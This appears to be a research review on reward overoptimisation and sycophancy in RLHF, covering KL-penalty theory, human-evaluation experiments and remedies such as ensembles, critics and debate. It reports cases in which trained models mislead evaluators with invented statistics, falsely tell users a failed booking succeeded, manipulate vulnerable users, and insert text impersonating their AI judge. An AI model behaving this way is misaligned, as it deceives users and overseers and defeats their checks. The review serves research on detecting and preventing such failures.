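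Limiting KL divergence can also fail to prevent strange outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while true quality barely changes.

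Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Responses scoring above 1,000 are then one in a billion. A policy that gives them 1% of the time gains at least about 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gives responses scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 tries, it gains about the same amount at a divergence of about 0.002. With a light tail, where the chance is exp(−t), both strategies have a divergence of about 10, so seeking out more extreme errors doesn't lower the divergence.

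Such policies are possible, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect this failure mainly when developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value, and they note that a bounded reward prevents it.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Independence means that knowing how good a response is doesn't help you predict the error in its score. Sycophancy violates this condition because the error favours false answers. In the opening example, the scores are bounded, so there are no heavy tails, but correct answers still fall from 50% to 12% at β = 4.

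The result can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. The responses with the highest rewards are then mostly mediocre ones whose errors raised their reward.

The evidence suggests that heavy tails are uncommon in current reward models but that dependence is not. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two public reward models looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. An automated search found odd token sequences with high scores, but the base policy was very unlikely to produce them. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the base policy and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under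 Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They had to create heavy tails artificially, by raising scores to powers as high as ten while keeping their order. Quality as judged by a stronger reward model then rose and collapsed under a KL penalty. It held up better under penalties that punish large changes in probability more severely.

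Experiments have nonetheless found overoptimisation with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the models' errors depend on true quality. They also warn that future rewards could have heavy tails. Financial returns have heavy tails, for instance, so some rewards based on real outcomes might be more prone to this failure than human ratings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a condition that a developer could check. They require that the learned reward and true quality have a positive correlation ρ over the base policy's responses. They then prove that

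true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (reward gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²)

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. If a response becomes a thousand times more likely, it contributes about 999 to the average that defines χ², but only ln(1,000), or 6.9, to the one that defines KL. A policy therefore cannot gain much reward from rare, extreme errors while keeping χ² small, as it can with KL. With ρ = 0.8, a reward gain of 1 and χ² = 1, true quality rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 for the same reward gain, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem also does not cover policies that give responses the base policy never gives.

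The guarantee covers average quality over all prompts, so sycophancy can still occur on some of them. In the mixed case above, where the reward is right on 65% of prompts, ρ is 0.3 if the scores are centred for each prompt. The theorem then guarantees that the overall share of correct answers rises by at least 6 percentage points, and it actually rises by 11, from 50% to 61%. On the 35% of prompts where the reward is wrong, the share still falls to 12%.

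Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for true quality. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81, almost as high as the 16.94 from the best chi-squared penalty, the one with the guarantee. The difference was smaller than the variation between random seeds in the KL runs. But the researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the larger model's scores, which a developer with only preference labels could not do.

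The value of ρ is also unknown without some measure of true quality. Accuracy at predicting labels doesn't establish it, because a reward model that predicts the labels well also reproduces their biases. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, but the developer still has to supply that correlation.

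Other methods change the reward instead of restricting the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. With an ordinary reward model, the policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but with the pessimistic model it did better without it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true scores for a prompt may differ from the learned ones by a total of up to δ, and minimise the policy's largest possible loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Their method reached a peak quality of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for a standard algorithm, as judged by a separate reward model.

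This hedging helps when the errors are unpredictable, but it cannot reverse a consistent bias. In the opening example, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 75% agreement for δ = 1 and 62.5% for δ = 2. Agreement never falls below 50%, however large δ becomes, because the method still treats the answer with the higher learned reward as more likely to be better.

### What a correction needs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

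λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the opening example, λ is 0.5 at every β, which brings agreement back to 50%. In the example with rare flattering answers, λ is 0 at β = 0.5 and 1.7 at β = 2, so a penalty chosen for weaker training would fail under stronger training.

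Among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base policy, the penalised one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. In that sense it keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the labels. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with false beliefs half the time before training would still do so afterwards. Reducing agreement to 12% at β = 4 would take a penalty of 1. Calculating λ separately for every prompt is impractical, so the paper suggests a single value for all prompts with false beliefs, but this prevents an increase only on average.

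Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty, based on a probe, reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty keeps more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

The penalty also needs two things that preference labels do not contain. The first is a detector of agreement, which could be an AI judge or a small classifier. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs and that a response can endorse a belief through selective framing, so a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The second is knowledge of which beliefs are false. If a model confirms a true belief 90% of the time and the reward is otherwise neutral, mistakenly applying the penalty of 0.5 would cut this rate to 55% at β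 = 4.

A developer could sometimes avoid the second requirement by varying what the user claims to believe. Suppose the true answer to a question is "no". When the user suggests "yes", raters prefer "yes" by 0.5, and when the user suggests "no", they prefer "no" by 2. If these gaps combine a fixed bonus for agreement with a fixed preference for "no", the bonus is 1.25 and the preference is 0.75. The developer can then subtract 1.25 from the score of every answer that agrees with the user, without looking up the truth, and "no" leads by 0.75 in both cases.

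This still requires a way to detect when an answer agrees with the user, and a judgement that the user's opinion should not affect the reward, which is reasonable for facts but less so for matters of taste. It also works only if raters tend to prefer the true answer once the bonus for agreement is removed. If they share the user's misconception, they will prefer the false answer whatever the user says they believe, and stronger training will make that answer more common. Correcting this requires a source other than those raters' preferences to establish which answer is true.

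## Experiments that train on approval and measure quality separately

The theory predicts that training will enlarge a bias in the labels, but not how large the effect will be with real raters and models. To measure it, researchers train a policy on a stand-in for human approval and then score its outputs against a standard that training never used, such as an answer key. If approval rises while that score stays flat or falls, the policy has learned to win more approval without improving its outputs.

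This result alone does not show that the developer needed a second signal, because better-informed raters or a more accurate reward model might have prevented it. To test whether a second signal was needed, researchers must also train the same policy in other ways, such as on the answer key itself or on better judgements. Most experiments lack at least one of these comparisons.

### Errors that people miss

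In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs on two tasks before and after training. In the reading task, which uses the QuALITY dataset, the model gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers and writes an argument for its choice. The answer key comes from three to five people who read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, which uses the APPS dataset, the model writes a Python program. The program counts as correct if it passes every unit test for the problem (34 on average).

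The researchers started from models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and trained them with three rewards. For reading, one reward came from a general model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and the other from a task-specific model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. They chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

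Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading outputs, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody in either group knew whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

Across 250 questions per task, the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct (the human approval rate) rose in all three cases, while actual correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct (the false positive rate) rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

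| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the rise. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, although with so few people the increase was only just statistically significant (p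 = 0.049).

The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics. Its arguments for them were also more consistent than those of the earlier model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote.

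The programming reward is an automatic check of correctness rather than a preference label, so by this report's definition it is already a second signal, though a deliberately weak one. The result therefore supports the case against human approval only to the extent that two easy tests resemble a human evaluator. It also shows that a second signal can fail in the same way as approval if it covers only the easy cases.

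Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger, and it scored 99.3%. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a flawed output above a sound one, so guessing scores 50%. On the model trained with RLHF, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even at the best of many settings. The original method trains the probe on just two examples, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked if it is a helpful AI. A probe trained on many labelled errors might still work. But a model may write a faulty program without representing it as faulty, and then a probe for deception would find nothing.

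### What the reading model could see

The paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and the answer options as the policy's input on the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the input also included the start of each passage, cut off after about 480 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and for 86 to 89% of questions it was not. The reward models never received the passage. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, which left the policy little to learn except persuasive writing. When they reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

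Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. This is good evidence that the original reading result depended on the missing text or other details of the setup. Preference labels alone may not have produced the improvement, because the new prompts also describe an automatic check that marks whether each quotation appears in the passage.

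The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's errors are easier to spot. Its higher accuracy does not settle the question. If the false positive rate still rose from 47% to 70% while the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, evaluators would approve a wrong answer on 20% of questions instead of 24%, even though wrong answers had become much more convincing.

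Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs complicates this. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance. They don't count this as reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. But accuracy in the original experiment fell only from about 52% to about 50%, so the two results differ little.

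The critics did not rerun the programming experiment, whose code had less severe flaws. That experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, despite its artificial reward.

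Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. They added that they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving. The critics object that the paper does not mention this choice and describes its pipeline as standard. They do not dispute the underlying risk, and Carroll co-led a study that demonstrates it with simulated users. On either account, the reading experiment is an example of raters seeing only part of what happened, which RLHF can already remedy by showing them the rest.

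### Training on correctness instead

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models on correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for passing all the unit tests. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards.

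The evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated on programming, but on reading they often said they were unsure, because the reward did not encourage good explanations and the model's arguments were generally unconvincing. A developer whose product has to justify its answers would probably want to combine the two kinds of reward, which the study did not try.

This is the study's most direct test of a second signal, and the result favours using one. But the answer key for the reading task comes from people who had time to read the whole passage, so a defender of RLHF could cite the reading result as evidence that careful human judgements make a better training signal than hurried ones. The programming half compares two easy tests with the full set, so it shows that a thorough check works better than a weak one, but it involves no preference labels.

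### Where quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

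The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Two formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-N sampling: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how quickly quality improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β has nothing to do with optimisation strength.)

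For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance. With the invented values a = 0.6 and b = 0.15, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, which means picking the best of about 150 drafts. Picking the best of 60,000 would lose about a third of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning implies a slower decline, in which the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N.

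Larger proxies and more labels both improved the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and it did not exploit the proxy any more than the smaller policy did.

At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the widely used KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without it, but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made training settle sooner, so its effect was similar to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Stopping early can still prevent a great deal of damage, as in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, but the proxy reward can't be used to tell when to stop.

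These experiments contain no rater bias, because the gold model's preferences define what counts as good. The decline in quality comes entirely from the proxy imitating the gold model imperfectly, and more labels can reduce that error. The experiments therefore support larger reward models, more labels and careful optimisation more than they support a second signal. The decline also shows that the proxy's errors are not just independent, normally distributed noise, which fits Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that reward errors depend on true quality.

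Later work extended the finding to DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement learning formula fits its results when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. The effect of the number of labels is less well understood. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it, so a developer cannot use their results to work out how many labels would be enough.

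### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) report that real labels are biased toward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public human preference dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A simple statistical model based on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of human choices in data it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

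Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This reward model had learned to judge helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from AI feedback. Its effect on sycophancy depended on how they used it. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier model, the assistant repeated users' mistakes less often and was less likely to change its answer to match a user's belief. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

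They also collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that endorsed them. The reward model scored these answers above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, working without internet access, also usually preferred the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

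For these misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 sycophantic drafts and compared three ways of choosing among them. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a draft that endorsed the error about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that always preferred the truth still picked such a draft about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of drafts contained no correction. The 50-point gap roughly measures how much a perfect second signal could have added. However, the experiment only tested selection among drafts from a model prompted to be sycophantic, and nobody trained a model on the ideal selector.

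The remaining method used the same reward model but inserted a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation. It selected truthful answers more often than the ordinary version did, though far less often than the ideal selector. The reward model therefore already contained some information about truth, and a written instruction was enough to use it.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to released ones. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every version with further training. That training included imitating demonstrations as well as learning from preferences, so the finding does not show that preference labels are the cause.

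### Feedback from users

Some developers would like to train on the reactions of ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this by training Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models playing the users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool fails while it tries to book a trip, but the user cannot see the error. Simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This resembles the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' theory, but here an actual language model learned the behaviour, within a few rounds of training.

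In another setting, users wanted approval for harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging the habit, and the background descriptions of this 2% implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average quality score across all users would barely change. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

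Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in preference data about safe behaviour reduced the harm only a little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training on the rest, which helped more. In the booking task, however, training with this filter as a second signal moved the policy from lying to talking users out of the trip, which the filter often failed to catch.

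The study used only simulated users, and its authors acknowledge that some of the feedback is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users who behave this way would be enough to produce the effect. The risk is lower with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can only exploit weaknesses that raters share.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. When the model played a life coach, larger models exploited users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). A model could also earn high ratings harmlessly in this setting, for example through a better tone, and the larger models tended to do so. In the other two settings,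 general advice and political questions, larger models exploited users more (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72). A flawed reward therefore does not always produce harm, but a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer.

### Newer models and AI judges

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same separation in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models trained to change a listener's beliefs about court cases from the Old Bailey in London became more likely to give false information and misrepresent evidence, especially when the listener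 was hard to persuade. The behaviour carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice. The reward measured persuasion directly, so the result shows the effect of training with no reward for truthfulness.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained the most capable policy in these experiments, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the answer key. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

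Kenton and colleagues also tried the comparison format that RLHF uses, showing the AI judge two solutions and asking which was better. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. This is evidence against the idea that comparisons are inherently harder to exploit than scores, although the same outputs might not have misled a person.

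An AI judge can pass more of a policy's answers even when no more of them are correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on school mathematics problems, with little room to reason. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from three model families still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou also notes that the gap between pass rate and accuracy can be at most the share of answers that are wrong, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 5 points, so this failure matters most on tasks that the model cannot yet do well.

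### How much better judgements recover

Kenton and colleagues' study includes both comparisons that most others lack. The same policy reached a peak accuracy of 77.3% when trained on the answer key, 4.7 points above its peak with the judge alone. When a second copy of the policy criticised each solution before the judge decided, the judge-trained peak rose to 74.7% and accuracy no longer collapsed afterwards. The criticism therefore closed about 45% of the gap without giving the judge any new facts about which answers were right. This contradicts any claim that a drop in quality under approval training must come from a lack of outside information.

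The timing of a judgement can also matter. In *RLHS* (2025), a model trained on users' immediate satisfaction in a simulated shop learned to claim that products had features they lacked, such as 8K resolution. Satisfaction rose steadily while the users' true benefit fell below zero. When the simulated users instead gave their ratings after learning more about how their purchase had turned out, the model told them when a product did not meet their needs, and the true benefit improved. These ratings still expressed approval but now reflected an outcome, so this remedy is partly better labelling and partly a second signal.

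A small amount of outside information may also be enough to stabilise training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned from an evaluator's yes-or-no answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. Including the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

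## Experiments that rely on human data alone

Defenders of RLHF had long expected judges to do better with help, such as the criticism in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. They agree that people make mistakes when they compare answers quickly and without help, but they want to improve the judging before looking for a replacement.

### The case for better feedback

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that gave RLHF its standard form, argued in his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to take actions that score well. He expects simple versions of this to run into difficulties and perhaps to be "totally unworkable", because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model could behave well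 until it has a chance to do irreversible harm.

But many of the proposed solutions also learn from expensive human evaluations. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, then use the assistants to help judge harder tasks. Christiano considers both plausible for systems somewhat more capable than people, and thinks that almost all the arguments against the general approach apply only above human level, though how far above is unclear. Christiano claims that human evaluation can remain the basis of training for a long time if developers keep improving it, not that unaided comparisons are enough.

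Jan Leike, who later took over Christiano's team at OpenAI, was encouraged by how little labelling RLHF needed. InstructGPT used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) Leike points out that people could have labelled every episode. Doing so would remove the need for a reward model and prevent the overoptimisation caused by its imperfect imitation of raters, but it would not correct the raters' own mistakes.

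To reduce those mistakes, Leike relies on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. A bug can take hours to find but only a minute to confirm once someone has pointed to the line. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) applies the same idea to the assistants. An assistant that only evaluates has an easier job than the model it evaluates, so the assistant's work should be easier for people to check, and the same should hold for each further assistant in the chain.

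### More careful and fresher labels

OpenAI's early work on summaries shows how much models can gain from better labelling. In a 2019 experiment, contractors rated a model's summaries highly while the researchers considered them fairly poor. For the next project, the researchers trained the contractors more thoroughly, stayed in close contact with them and monitored their agreement. The resulting paper, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), reports that contractors then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). People preferred summaries from a model trained on these labels to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation.

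So the researchers closed a gap between approval and quality without a second signal. But they noticed the problem because they could recognise a good summary themselves, and their final measure was still human preference.

Labels can also go out of date, because a reward model fitted to an early policy's outputs may score a later policy's outputs inaccurately. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected new comparisons about once a week using their latest models. In a controlled test with equal numbers of labels, crowd workers preferred the model whose training data included the newer comparisons. The test measured only approval, so it can't show whether the answers were more accurate or just more appealing.

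Fresh labels correct errors in the reward model but not a bias that raters bring to every round. Repeated training can compound the effect of that bias. Suppose raters prefer agreement with a false belief 62% of the time in every round, and a developer trains at β = 1, using the result of each round as the base policy for the next. Starting from 50%, the agreement rate rises to 62%, 73%, 82% and 88% over four rounds. A single round at β = 4 gives the same final rate.

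Changing who does the labelling might reduce the bias itself. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who rate answers to their own prompts implies that separate labellers should produce a less sycophantic model, but nobody has tested this directly. In the public dataset where Sharma and colleagues found a preference for matching the user's beliefs, the crowd workers who chose between the answers had also written the prompts. That fits the conjecture, but the dataset had no comparison group of separate labellers. A test would need both groups to judge the same pairs of answers. Separate labellers would not solve the problem completely, since the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' test of common misconceptions had not written the prompts and still made mistakes.

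### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models on the same labels and distrust scores on which they disagree. Suppose five models all give response A a score of 2, while four give response B a score of 4 and the fifth gives it −1. B has the higher average, 3, but a cautious developer who compares the lowest scores will choose A. A less extreme option is to subtract from the average a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

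Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a larger reward model in place of the human, and also tried flipping 25% of the labels to imitate noisy raters. Their ensembles usually had five members that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-N sampling, the cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved final quality by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimisation, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing quality.

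This is strong evidence that ensembles can fix random errors in reward models. But these experiments, like Gao and colleagues', contained no consistent rater bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles on dialogue and summarisation in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data could disagree widely about a trained policy's outputs. Ensembles helped more when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but some failures remained because every reward model in the ensemble made the same mistake. One policy wrote more and more of its answers as lists, and another, trained to write factually consistent summaries, made them shorter and less specific.

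Sycophancy is likely to be this kind of shared error. If raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, every member trained on enough of their labels will score agreement about 0.5 higher than correction. Taking the lowest of the five scores will barely change that difference.

### Critics that help raters

A critic is a model that points out possible flaws in an output before a person judges it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI collected human-written critiques of summaries and trained a model to imitate them. Other people then looked for flaws in summaries, and those who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more than those who didn't. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead.

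Finding more flaws does not necessarily make overall judgements more accurate, and the task was easy. In OpenAI's post about the study, Leike, Wu and Yeh acknowledge that people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. The study also found that models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without describing the flaw, so a model's critique may omit useful information that the model has.

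McAleese and colleagues studied a harder task, reviewing code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The researchers then trained a critic model with RLHF, using human ratings of its critiques. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught a similar number of real bugs.

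A critic is useful for training if it helps raters make better decisions. Leike describes an experiment in which people judged whether programs were correct without running them or writing tests, and the researchers compared their verdicts with test results. People with the critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would produce a clearer effect.

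A good critic might not help raters much. In a hypothetical case, raters notice 30% of serious bugs by themselves, a critic names 80% of the bugs, and raters confirm 90% of those it names. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the raters', raters now catch 78% of bugs. If the critic names only the bugs that raters would have noticed anyway, raters still catch just 30%. If it reports a nonexistent bug in 40% of sound programs and raters believe it a quarter of the time, they will reject 10% of sound programs because of the critic.

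### Whether a critic is a second signal

A person who reads a critique and then chooses between two answers still produces a preference label. If they check the critique themselves, it has pointed them to evidence already in the output. Saunders and colleagues' critic also learned to critique from human writing. In this case the critic is best seen as a way to collect better preference labels.

If the rater trusts the critic without checking, the label reflects the critic's opinion and is closer to AI feedback than to human feedback. A developer could estimate how often this happens by showing raters some false critiques and counting how many they accept.

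The critic's own training can also include a second signal. When a contractor inserts a bug into a program, the developer knows that the altered version is probably worse than the original, whatever a rater thinks of either. Leike recommends using such altered outputs to measure progress when no one knows how good the original was, but warns that making the flaws look natural is difficult. McAleese and colleagues used their knowledge of the inserted bugs to train the critic, so their method combined human preferences with information about correctness.

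### Debate

A critic helps only if it reports flaws accurately. Debate adds an opponent that can challenge misleading claims. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about long passages, where each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Two models read the passage and argued for opposing answers over several rounds. The judge could not read the passage, but an automatic tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it.

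Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, by contrast, evaluators made more errors after a single model had learned through training to win approval. The setups differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that persuasiveness does less harm when an equally persuasive opponent argues the other side.

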